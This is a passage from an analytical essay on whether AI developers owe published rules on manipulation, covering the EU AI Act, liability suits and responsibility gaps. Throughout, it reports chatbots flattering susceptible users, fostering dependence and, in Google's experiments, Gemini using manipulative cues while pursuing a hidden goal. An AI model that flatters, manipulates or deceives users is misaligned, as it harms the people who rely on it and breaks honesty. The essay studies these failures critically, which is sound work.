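This kind of correction depends on people noticing the problem. GPT-4o flattered so many people so heavily that they complained within days. If it had flattered only the most susceptible users, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do, most people would have seen nothing unusual, and those affected might have liked the answers.

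### GovAI's proposals for showing compliance

Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, also argues that users may not recognise when they have been manipulated. Outsiders therefore need evidence from the developer. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers publish their behaviour documents, report how well their models follow them, and describe what they do to make the models follow them.

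Before a release, the developer would report a test result for each behaviour in the document or explain why it had not tested it. OpenAI would have to do this for a rule against encouraging dependence, for example. If OpenAI had followed this practice in April 2025, the missing test for sycophancy would have been visible before the update came out.

After release, developers would keep checking real conversations, in a way that protects privacy, and regularly publish the results. This is especially important for behaviour that develops slowly, because a test of a few messages won't show whether a companion chatbot makes somebody dependent over six months. Developers would also keep a public record of serious violations, including how severe each one was, how they investigated it and what they changed afterwards. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode contains most of this, but readers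 have to know it exists and find it among the company's other posts.

A developer could describe its process by naming the employee responsible for compliance, setting a target for each behaviour, and saying whether staff can report serious violations outside the normal chain of command. Chan also suggests using hardware signatures to prove that the system prompt in use matches the published one. That would let outsiders confirm that xAI's public copies of Grok's prompts are accurate.

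Chan acknowledges that, under these proposals, companies could exaggerate their results and outsiders might struggle to interpret even honest ones. GPT-4o, for example, failed 28 per cent of OpenAI's own tests but had violations in only 11.7 per cent of the outside audit's conversations, because the two used different questions and standards. Chan also notes that some information about training is commercially sensitive or could help people get round the safeguards.

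A more serious risk, Chan warns, is that reporting could make the documents worse, because a developer that has to publish a score for every rule has a reason to make difficult rules vague or leave them out. Rules on manipulation would be obvious candidates, since manipulation is much harder to measure than whether a model produces a forbidden type of content. The proposals also would not help users of a model whose developer has published no behaviour document. Google DeepMind once wrote behaviour rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, but Chan notes that it is unclear whether they still apply to its models.

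## What the law requires whatever the policy says

A developer has legal duties about how its model treats people even if it has published no conduct rule. The most direct is in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits companies from supplying or using an AI system that relies on subliminal techniques or on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). For the ban to apply, the techniques must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system is prohibited only if it meets all of these conditions.

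### Whom the ban covers

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, gives the most detailed reading of the article. National regulators rely on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

The ban applies to deployers and providers. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. OpenAI is a provider of ChatGPT, and Google is a provider of the Gemini app. The ban also covers a company based outside the EU if it offers its system in the EU, whether through an app, a cloud service or a download.

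The law mostly exempts private individuals. A man who asks a chatbot for messages to frighten his widowed mother into signing over her house is using it for a personal purpose, so he has no duties as a deployer unless what he does is a crime. The law still binds the company that supplied the chatbot, whereas a use policy binds the man and not the company.

The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from this article. The man who retrains an open-weight model to insult lonely subscribers therefore can't rely on the exemption if he sells the companion in Europe, even though Mistral's use policy wouldn't apply to him. The original developer's position is less clear. The article covers AI systems, meaning working products, and the European Commission divides responsibility according to who can best prevent the harm. A developer that published a well-behaved model has little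 control over what others later train it to do.

Research before release is also exempt. A company can experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory, and the ban applies once the company puts the product on the market.

### Techniques, and whether anyone has to intend them

Subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice, have little to do with text chatbots. Manipulative techniques are more relevant, though the Act doesn't define them. The guidelines describe them as exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence, according to the second post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This description is close to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition and doesn't require a false statement. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. The law firm Freshfields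 gives the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative.

Recital 29 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers both hidden techniques and those that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". A guilt trip could therefore qualify even if the customer recognises it.

The word "purposefully" appears to impose the requirement of intent that makes Google's and Meta's use rules so hard to apply to a model, but the article also covers techniques with the objective *or the effect* of distorting behaviour. The legislators added "effect" to the Commission's original proposal, which covered only systems intended to modify behaviour. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on false and misleading AI output, argues that the article prohibits manipulation only where it is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful. That reading is hard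 to reconcile with the word "effect", and manipulation needn't be subliminal because the article lists its three kinds of technique as alternatives.

Under the guidelines, a system can manipulate people without its developer or deployer intending harm. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban still applies unless the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent it. A court might give "purposefully" more weight than the Commission does. But on the Commission's reading, a developer whose training rewarded flattery would have to show both that nobody had wanted a flattering model and what it did to prevent one.

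The guidelines also make an exception for hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by mistake, if the developer has warned users about them. If the bank's chatbot mistakenly told a customer that the government guaranteed the savings fund, a notice that the chatbot can be wrong might take the case outside the ban. The exception wouldn't cover the chatbot's use of true stories to play on her anxiety, because those aren't hallucinations.

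The true stories raise a different difficulty. The guidelines allow a system to appeal to emotions as long as it is transparent and its information is accurate. The bank's chatbot is accurate, but it is hardly transparent if it has noticed that the customer is anxious and doesn't tell her that this is why it keeps telling her about poverty. *Beyond Accuracy* is more persuasive on cases like this, when it argues that the Act deals poorly with answers that are plausible and not inaccurate but still mislead.

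### Distorted decisions and significant harm

To materially distort behaviour, a technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The idea comes from the EU's law on unfair commercial practices, which requires only that a practice be likely to influence the average consumer. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer may be a poor guide when a system tailors its messages to each person. For example, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained would have seemed harmless to an average user because it behaved badly only with the few users who rewarded it.

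The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators have to consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They also need a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

Many cases of manipulation would fail this test. Customers of the shop that answers each cancellation with a sad story about a coffee farmer lose only the price of a few more bags of coffee. The retired teacher lost most of her savings, so she would have a better case if she lived in the EU. But she would have difficulty showing causation, because the developer could argue that she would have backed her friend's restaurant anyway.

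According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines list companion chatbots designed to increase user engagement among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, but only if they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices. That leaves open which ways of keeping a lonely person talking are manipulative. The Bundesnetzagentur does give chatbots that promote self-harm as an example of a prohibited system.

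*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper about language-model chatbots, predicts that significant harm will be difficult to prove. The harm from a long relationship with a chatbot builds up slowly and may have other causes. The paper argues that if a regulator did prove such harm, the chatbot would be banned outright. A regulator may well hesitate to ban a product with hundreds of millions of users. The guidelines allow for cumulative effects but require the effect on each individual to be significant. The sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured, which made people somewhat less willing to apologize, would probably not meet that threshold, however many people it affected.

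Article 5(1)(b) contains a separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness is not listed. A companion that exploited loneliness would have to come under Article 5(1)(a), which isn't limited to particular groups.

### What the developer of a general chatbot must do

The guidelines state that a general-purpose chatbot could use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm, and they expect its developer to take proportionate measures against this before putting it on the market. Developers must not supply systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way, which covers both the model's own conduct and misuse.

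The measures include safe design, technical safeguards, user control, clear instructions and restrictions on use. The European Commission also expects developers to rule out prohibited practices in their terms, but a use policy can't replace the safeguards. A deployer can't defend itself by pointing to the developer's policy, because the ban applies to deployers regardless of their contract with the developer.

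None of this obliges a company to write a conduct rule, let alone publish one. However, the measures have to be "effective and verifiable", and a company probably can't verify that its chatbot doesn't manipulate people without deciding what it counts as manipulation.

National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, and anyone who believes a company has broken it can complain to an authority. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the first post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The post also describes the enforcement system as highly fragmented.

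### The code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for the developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The code's text on manipulation, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

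The code requires every signatory to this chapter to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The words "enabling", "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that a person is planning the manipulation, which helps explain why Google and xAI treat it as misuse in their frameworks.

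The code also covers the model's own tendencies. Its list of possible sources of risk includes a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", with manipulation and deception as the examples. It defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the model intends this. Developers must test models' capabilities, propensities or effects, and keep gathering information about them after release.

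But the code gives propensities less weight when a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Developers must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, and *may* also take its propensities into account. A company can therefore comply with the code by using a threshold like Google's, which depends on how effectively a model can manipulate people rather than how often it does.

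A developer could also treat flattery or dependence as a separate risk, because the code includes public mental health among the subjects to consider. The developer would first have to decide that the risk was specific to the most advanced models, but older and smaller models flatter people too.

The reporting duties may matter more to individual users. A signatory has 10 days to tell the authorities after learning that its model was involved in someone's death, and 15 days if the model was involved in serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. These deadlines apply whether a user misused the model or the model behaved badly by itself.

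Little of this information has to become public. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish summaries of those reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but they don't have to include the specification of how the model should behave.

As of September 2026, Google and Mistral had signed the whole code, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had signed none of it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" in a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far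 beyond the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta must still comply with the Act, as Euronews (2025) noted, but has to show its compliance another way.

### Product liability

A fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate the person who was harmed, so people seeking compensation need liability law, which the Act leaves in place. The EU's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable use.

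Under the directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so xAI's term making users responsible for whatever Grok tells them would be no defence. A court may reduce the compensation if the claimant was partly at fault, which could include breaking a use policy. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Such an order could reveal unpublished conduct rules, such as Meta's internal standards.

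The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Although the AI Act counts financial harm, the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the retired teacher couldn't use it to recover her £40,000.

In the United States, families have sued chatbot companies on the theory that a chatbot's conduct can be a design defect. The leading ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother brought the case in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the companion app Character.AI. She sued both the app's maker and Google, which had close ties to it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in it. She also allowed a claim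 that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

The line between words and design is hard to draw for manipulation. A message that makes a user feel guilty for leaving consists of words, but it may result from a design decision to train the model on engagement. The court never had to decide the question, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others.

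OpenAI has used its policy for users as a defence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that its design fostered dependence. OpenAI replied in a court filing that he had misused the product, citing terms that require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. This is the company's argument, not a court ruling. It is a weak answer to a claim about design, because a manufacturer generally has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and the rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm shows that OpenAI foresaw that use.

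The other developers have also been sued. In March 2026 the father of a Florida man sued Google, alleging that Gemini had deepened his son's delusions and encouraged his suicide. Google responded that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had repeatedly referred the son to a crisis line. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over misuse of Grok, alleging that its design was defective because it let other people create sexualised images of her. xAI then sued her, relying on a clause in its terms of service about where users may bring claims. Such a clause can help a company choose the court even if it doesn't defeat the claim.

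### Promises, silence and consumer protection

Consumer-protection law can apply even when nobody has suffered a serious injury. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can act against deceptive practices, which include statements and omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A published conduct rule can be such a statement. If a company told customers that its chatbot never encourages dependence while its own tests showed that it did, a regulator could treat the rule as deceptive.

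Developers that publish nothing avoid this risk. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long document that critics can quote, and the parents in the *Raine* case quoted it, alleging that revisions had weakened its rules on conversations about suicide. Meta has no public rule on flattery that it could be accused of breaking. The law may therefore discourage developers from publishing conduct rules, or encourage them to write only vague ones. OpenAI reduces its legal exposure by describing the Model Spec as a statement of intended behaviour and admitting that its models don't fully follow it.

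Saying nothing about manipulation protects a developer only partly, because US law also prohibits *unfair* practices, whether or not the developer has made a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. People who don't realise that a chatbot is manipulating them can't easily avoid being harmed, but a regulator would still have to prove the injury.

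European consumer law applies alongside the AI Act and may be more useful in small cases. It prohibits aggressive sales practices, including undue influence, if they are likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't. The coffee shop's guilt trips might break this rule without causing anything close to significant harm.

State attorneys general have made demands that don't depend on a company's published policies. In December 2025, more than forty of them wrote to 13 companies, including Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Mistral, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release, let independent auditors examine them, and notify users who had been exposed to harmful outputs. They warned that failing to act might break state law and asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. The letter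 can't create new legal duties, but it makes it harder for the companies to claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

### Could a US law require a conduct rule?

The simplest remedy for a missing conduct rule would be a law requiring developers to write one. In the United States, such a law would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. McMullan and Frazier argue that behaviour documents contain protected speech, because identifiable people write them to express a company's values. If Congress dictated a passage on a contested subject, courts would probably apply their strictest test, as they do when a law singles out speech for its content. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, and an order to insert text into Claude's constitution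 looks similar.

The government could argue that a behaviour document is a set of machine instructions written in English. Courts have applied a less demanding test to laws aimed at what computer code does. McMullan and Frazier accept this argument for practical provisions that any company might adopt, such as care with medical advice, but not for distinctive choices about honesty or whistleblowing. They also reject the argument that the documents are merely advertising, because the documents do much more than propose a sale.

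A rule against manipulation could count as an ordinary safety feature, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have one. It could also count as a value judgement, because the two companies disagree about white lies and a law would have to define where persuasion becomes manipulation. The First Amendment protects that sort of judgement most strongly.

Requiring companies to disclose their behaviour documents would be easier to defend. The Supreme Court allows the government to compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commerce. McMullan and Frazier think this would probably cover a law that made developers publish these documents or state whether they contain certain provisions. Google or Meta might then have to state whether it has a rule on manipulation. Requiring a company to certify its model as "non-manipulative" would be riskier, because an appeals court struck down a similar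 requirement that manufacturers report whether their products were "conflict free".

They may be too confident about disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court considered this compelled speech on controversial subjects. A company could make the same objection to a law requiring it to explain what it counts as manipulation.

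Laws about conduct are the most likely to survive a free-speech challenge, because a law can prohibit an act even when it is done with words. A state could ban companies from running chatbots that invent deadlines to rush a purchase, and let each developer decide whether to comply through a behaviour document, a filter or a system prompt. A company might reply that the chatbot's output is protected speech. Legal scholars are divided on this, and in *Garcia* Judge Conway declined to hold, at an early stage of the case, that Character.AI's output was speech.

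The argument may be weakest for developers without a behaviour document. McMullan and Frazier cite a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that the First Amendment may protect a company less when it lets a machine-learning system make its decisions. If a company tells a system only to maximize engagement, the output is hard to attribute to any person's views. A developer that has written down how its chatbot should treat people can more plausibly claim the chatbot's output as its own speech than one that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations.

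## What the difference implies about developers' responsibility

No law requires Google, Meta, xAI or Mistral to publish a rule on how its models may influence people. The case for saying that they should rests on a moral argument with four premises:

1. The developer shapes how the model influences users more than any user does.
2. Some of that influence can be manipulative even though no user asked for it.
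3. Whoever controls a foreseeable source of harm owes a standard for it.
4. Rules for users do not supply that standard.

If these claims are all true, a developer that has only rules for users meets only part of its responsibility. A "standard" here means a settled view of which kinds of influence are acceptable, definite enough for staff to train and test a model against it. The standard could be an internal document, so the argument doesn't yet show that the developer must publish anything.

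Experiments on flattery and on Gemini's use of manipulative cues support the second premise, which claims only that such influence can occur. The fourth premise is hard to dispute, because when a chatbot flatters a retired teacher into a bad investment, no person has broken a use rule. The claims about control and foreseeable harm are more open to dispute.

### Who controls the influence

A user can ask a chatbot to be blunt or to stop paying compliments, but this affects only that user's conversations. The developer chooses the training data and the behaviour to reward, and those choices affect everyone who uses the model. The deployer has more control than the user. The maker of a companion app, for example, chooses the audience, writes the character's personality and decides whether to message a subscriber who hasn't logged in for three days.

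The deployer may also know its users better. In Google's experiments, Akbulut and colleagues found that participants' responses in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't assume that influence works the same way everywhere. Chan suggests that companies building on a model have more expertise in their own field and stronger incentives to specify how the model should behave there. Google similarly writes in its safety guidance for businesses that build on Gemini that "the onus is on developers to apply these models responsibly", where "developers" means those businesses.

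This objection doesn't help a company that runs its own chatbot, as Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral all do. In other cases it shows that the developer and the deployer share responsibility. A deployer can't correct a habit of the model that it doesn't know about, and it may have trouble finding one. Google's guidance recommends collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to find problems, but people tend to rate flattering answers more highly. A business that followed this advice might conclude that its flattering chatbot was working well.

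In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) explains how a manufacturer normally passes responsibility to the person operating its machine. The operating manual describes what the machine does in normal use, which gives the operator control over it and therefore responsibility for the results. For everyday objects, common knowledge takes the place of a manual. Someone who burns down a house by using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

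A shop that deploys a chatbot needs the developer to explain how the model tends to treat people. Without that explanation, the shop can hardly take responsibility for a guilt trip it neither requested nor expected. So a developer that wants deployers to bear the responsibility has a reason to tell them more about the model's conduct. A behaviour document would provide only part of that information, because it describes how the developer intends the model to behave. Deployers also need test results, such as Google's figures on how often Gemini uses manipulative cues.

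### Can a developer foresee what a model will learn?

Matthias uses the example of the manual to argue that learning machines break this arrangement. He imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift had adjusted its own settings to the building's traffic, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Matthias holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives, so he thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer. He calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it does. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

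A chatbot's developer can set a standard for a type of behaviour without predicting each instance. It could make the same defence, that it had no way of knowing the model would tell this particular teacher that she had a rare instinct for business. But it could have known that a model trained on people's approval was likely to flatter some of them, because researchers had published evidence of this and OpenAI had withdrawn a model for flattering users.

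Matthias's own paper is compatible with this reply. In a footnote, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts at all if the manual didn't properly warn of the dangers. He also describes a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers couldn't prevent every error, so they made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms. They didn't know which patients it would misdiagnose, but they decided which kind of mistake it should tend to make. A developer makes a similar decision when it chooses whether a chatbot should risk being too discouraging or too flattering.

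Some philosophers think the responsibility gap is nothing to worry about. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version of this view from Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if people took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept learning machines on similar terms, as long as failures are as rare as technology allows and the risk to each person is as low as possible.

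Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the difficult question of what precautions are reasonable for AI. Their objection is especially strong for manipulation. Engineers know what it means for a bridge to fail, but a developer can't keep manipulation rare until it has decided what counts as manipulation. So even someone untroubled by the lack of a culprit should want developers to have a standard.

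### Harms with many contributors

Even if a developer can foresee flattery, it may be hard to find an individual responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson was among the first to describe it, in government decisions to which many officials contribute. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* cites a distinction by van de Poel and Zwart between two forms of the problem. In the first, something has gone wrong and nobody can identify who was responsible. The second concerns future outcomes that people can achieve only by acting together.

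A flattering chatbot fits both descriptions. Raters preferred answers with a little praise, an engineer gave those ratings more weight, and a manager tracked how often users came back. None of them did anything very bad. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic came about in much the same way.

A conduct rule mostly helps prevent future problems. It won't establish which employee was most at fault, but it can define what the raters, the engineer and the manager are jointly supposed to prevent. Someone also has to be in charge of applying it, since OpenAI released that update despite having a rule against sycophancy.

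Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps, and that closing one may leave the others open. The table applies their four forms of responsibility to the case of the retired teacher.

| Form of responsibility | Meaning | The teacher's case | What a conduct rule would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | Nobody intended the flattery, and each contributor may have an excuse | Staff could less easily plead that they hadn't thought of it |
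| Moral accountability | A person's duty to explain their reasons and actions to others | Staff may not be able to explain why the model praised her | Staff could at least say whether the praise was a fault |
| Public accountability | A public body's duty to explain its actions to a public forum | Doesn't apply directly, because the developer is a private company | Little, unless a public body used the model |
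| Active responsibility | A duty to prevent harm and promote shared values | Staff may not regard flattery as their concern | Preventing it would become part of their work |

Active responsibility is more relevant to a missing conduct rule than blame after an accident, which is the focus of most discussions of responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes her products make people's lives more comfortable and doesn't think it is her job to reduce any harm they do to people's well-being. Following van de Poel and Sand, they distinguish this failure to recognize an obligation from a failure of "virtue", in which people know their duty but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

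A conduct rule could help with both. The manager would learn from it that flattery is her concern. An engineer may already know that making a chatbot sound hurt is an easy way to raise engagement, and the rule would give that engineer better grounds for refusing than personal unease.

### Is manipulation too vague for a rule?

A developer might accept all this and still say that nobody can write a workable rule. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and graders disagree even about OpenAI's existing rules. A vague rule could also do harm. For example, a model trained to avoid frightening people might stop telling smokers plainly that smoking causes cancer.

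Developers already enforce vague rules against their users. Google bans misleading activities, for example, and OpenAI bans manipulating people but doesn't define manipulation. If a word is clear enough to justify closing a customer's account, the developer can't reasonably reject it as too vague for its own model.

Developers can also make a rule more precise by naming tactics. Google's researchers chose their eight manipulative cues after consulting independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, and wrote a definition and examples for each. Akbulut and colleagues report collecting 5,401 annotations from crowd workers to help check their automated judge, which still did badly on difficult examples. Vagueness is therefore a poor reason to have no rule, though it is a good reason to keep a rule narrow and expect disputes about borderline cases.

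### Would neutrality or honesty be enough?

Mistral AI's principle of neutrality has a serious argument behind it. Some adults want a companion that says it missed them, or a coach that shames them into going running. If a handful of companies decide which kinds of influence are healthy, they impose their own taste on everyone else, and these companies disagree even about white lies.

However, a model trained on people's ratings is never neutral. A developer that declines to choose how its model treats people in effect leaves the choice to the raters. Anyone who values free choice also has a reason to oppose manipulation, because it works by weakening a person's ability to choose. The teacher never asked for flattery, and a rule can allow the model to flatter people who do ask for it.

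It is harder to know what to do about a user who never asks for flattery but gives it a thumbs-up every time. Those ratings are only weak evidence of a choice, because the user may not realize that the model praises everybody, or that its answer left out the other side of an argument.

Another developer might reply that it already trains its models to be honest. Honesty in the broad sense excludes misleading emphasis as well as false statements. It would therefore rule out what the bank's chatbot does, which is to tell true stories about poverty in old age that together mislead the customer about their own risk.

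Google's experiments suggest that a general instruction to be honest doesn't cover all manipulation. Gemini used manipulative cues in 8.8 per cent of its replies when it had a hidden goal, even though the researchers had told it not to deceive anyone. Some manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt, doesn't require a false statement. The coffee shop's customer may believe nothing false about the farmer and still feel pressured into keeping her subscription. A developer with a strict honesty rule has less to regulate, but it still needs a rule about pressure.

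### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing the public a rule

Three claims are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that a company's training made a chatbot flatter people, that the company is to blame, and that it should have published a rule.

A developer is *causally* responsible if its choices helped to produce the harm. Researchers can test part of this by changing the reward and seeing whether the flattery stops. Others may share causal responsibility, as the friend who asked for the money does in the teacher's case. A developer can cause harm without being at fault, just as a careful doctor can when a patient has a rare reaction to a drug.

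Blame depends on what the developer knew and what it could reasonably have done. A developer that used people's ratings in 2022 could more easily say it hadn't expected them to reward so much flattery. That excuse became much weaker in 2025, when OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with GPT-4o. A developer that ignores the problem deserves some blame even if nobody happens to be hurt. Publishing a good rule doesn't remove the blame if the developer never checks whether the model follows it.

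Neither claim shows that the developer owes the public a written rule. The four premises support having a standard, but a company could keep that standard in a private document. Arguing for publication requires a further premise, such as that people are entitled to know how a system that influences them is supposed to influence them.

A developer could argue that an unpublished standard is sufficient. Diners care whether the food is safe, and they don't read the restaurant's hygiene procedures. Publication also carries legal risks. It doesn't guarantee candour either, because, as Chan notes, a developer is unlikely to list objectionable behaviour in a document it publishes.

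A company that trains and tests its models against a good private standard has done most of what it should under this argument. But the comparison with restaurants isn't very reassuring, because health inspectors work to published rules and people with food poisoning usually know they are ill. Chatbot developers have no equivalent public rule on how much flattery is too much, and the people affected often enjoy it.

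If Meta had published its internal standards, the passages that allowed romantic conversations with children would have faced criticism much earlier. Publishing such standards would also let parents read how a model is meant to treat children and choose a different one if they were dissatisfied, as Chan points out. Users could report behaviour that didn't match the document.

The case for publication is therefore strong for companies that run chatbots for the general public. It is weaker for a company that only supplies models to businesses, because it might meet its duty by informing those businesses, provided they told their users. Neither kind of company has to reveal details that would help people get round its safeguards.

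### Why developers wrote rules for users first

Developers may have had several reasons for writing rules for their users first, and the reasons affect how much blame they deserve. One is habit, since AI companies adopted use policies from websites and social media. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, connect the spread of such clauses in model licences, including Llama's, with concern about "negligent or malicious uses of AI". A company that starts from this concern will naturally write a list of forbidden uses. Habit explains where the lists came from, but not why Google and Meta still had no behaviour document more than two years after OpenAI published one.

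Another reason is that, under contract law, a contract can bind a person or a company but not a model, so rules for the model don't belong in the terms of service. This explains why use policies contain so few rules for the model's conduct, but not why a company would publish none elsewhere, since it could put them in a second document, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

Legal caution can explain more of the pattern. Wan and colleagues observe that terms of use describe how liability passes between developers, deployers and users, which can help a developer defend itself in court. But reporting a model's risks may lead to lawsuits. A cautious lawyer would therefore be more comfortable publishing rules for users than rules for the model.

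OpenAI and Anthropic operate under much the same law, and both publish rules for users and rules for their models. Wan and colleagues found such large differences between companies that they attribute much of the variation to each company's own choices. Scores for disclosure about model behaviour ranged from 0 per cent for Mistral to 100 per cent for Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs.

The least flattering explanation is financial. If a company profits when people spend longer with its chatbot, it has a reason not to promise that the chatbot will let them leave. This motive is at least plausible for Meta, which trained its AI characters to increase engagement.

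If engagement were the main motive for withholding information across the industry, companies that sell mostly to businesses should disclose more, and on average they do. The four companies that Wan and colleagues class as enterprise-focused averaged 81 per cent for disclosure about model behaviour, compared with 61 per cent for the other nine. But three of those four were also unusually open about how they acquired their training data, which has little to do with engagement. And OpenAI publishes a very detailed rulebook even though it runs a hugely popular consumer chatbot.

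Habit and contract law probably explain how the difference began, but legal caution better explains why it has lasted. There is direct evidence of Meta's interest in engagement, but none that this interest led it to omit a rule. A company that never considered the matter is less to blame than one that left out a rule to protect its engagement figures, though both need the same standard. The remedy may also differ, because a company that merely overlooked the matter may correct the omission when someone points it out. Matthias has come to favour pressure. Nearly twenty years after his paper, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

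### A sample conduct rule

A developer could publish a rule as short as this:

> The model should influence people only in ways that help them decide for themselves. It should not use fear, guilt, flattery, false urgency, group pressure or self-doubt to move people further than the facts justify. If it has a side to argue or something to sell, it should say so before trying to persuade anyone. It should not pressure people to continue a conversation or encourage them to depend on it. Users may ask for one-sided arguments, praise, harsh coaching or role-play, and may stop this at any time, but neither ratings nor a deployer's instructions can substitute for the user's own request. These limits apply even if nobody intended the influence or it would benefit the person.

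Under clause (a), the bank's chatbot could mention poverty in old age once as a reason to save, but it couldn't keep returning to the subject until the anxious customer gave in. The model that praised the teacher's instinct for business would also break this clause, and the developer couldn't defend it by saying that users like praise or that nobody intended the result.

"Further than the facts justify" is the vaguest phrase in the draft. It allows a model to alarm a smoker, because the danger is great. It also lets the fitness coach present good evidence, but not shame a client who hasn't asked for harsh coaching. Graders would still disagree about how worrying a warning about a small risk should sound. The developer could reduce but not remove these disagreements by publishing examples alongside the rule, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec.

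Businesses would probably object most to clause (b), since human salespeople don't announce their targets. But customers expect salespeople to sell and may not expect a chatbot to. Participants in Google's policy experiments rated Gemini fairly balanced and objective while it was secretly arguing for one side. For a shop's chatbot, a line at the top of the chat saying that it recommends the shop's own products might be enough. A deployer could still choose the topics, the tone and the products.

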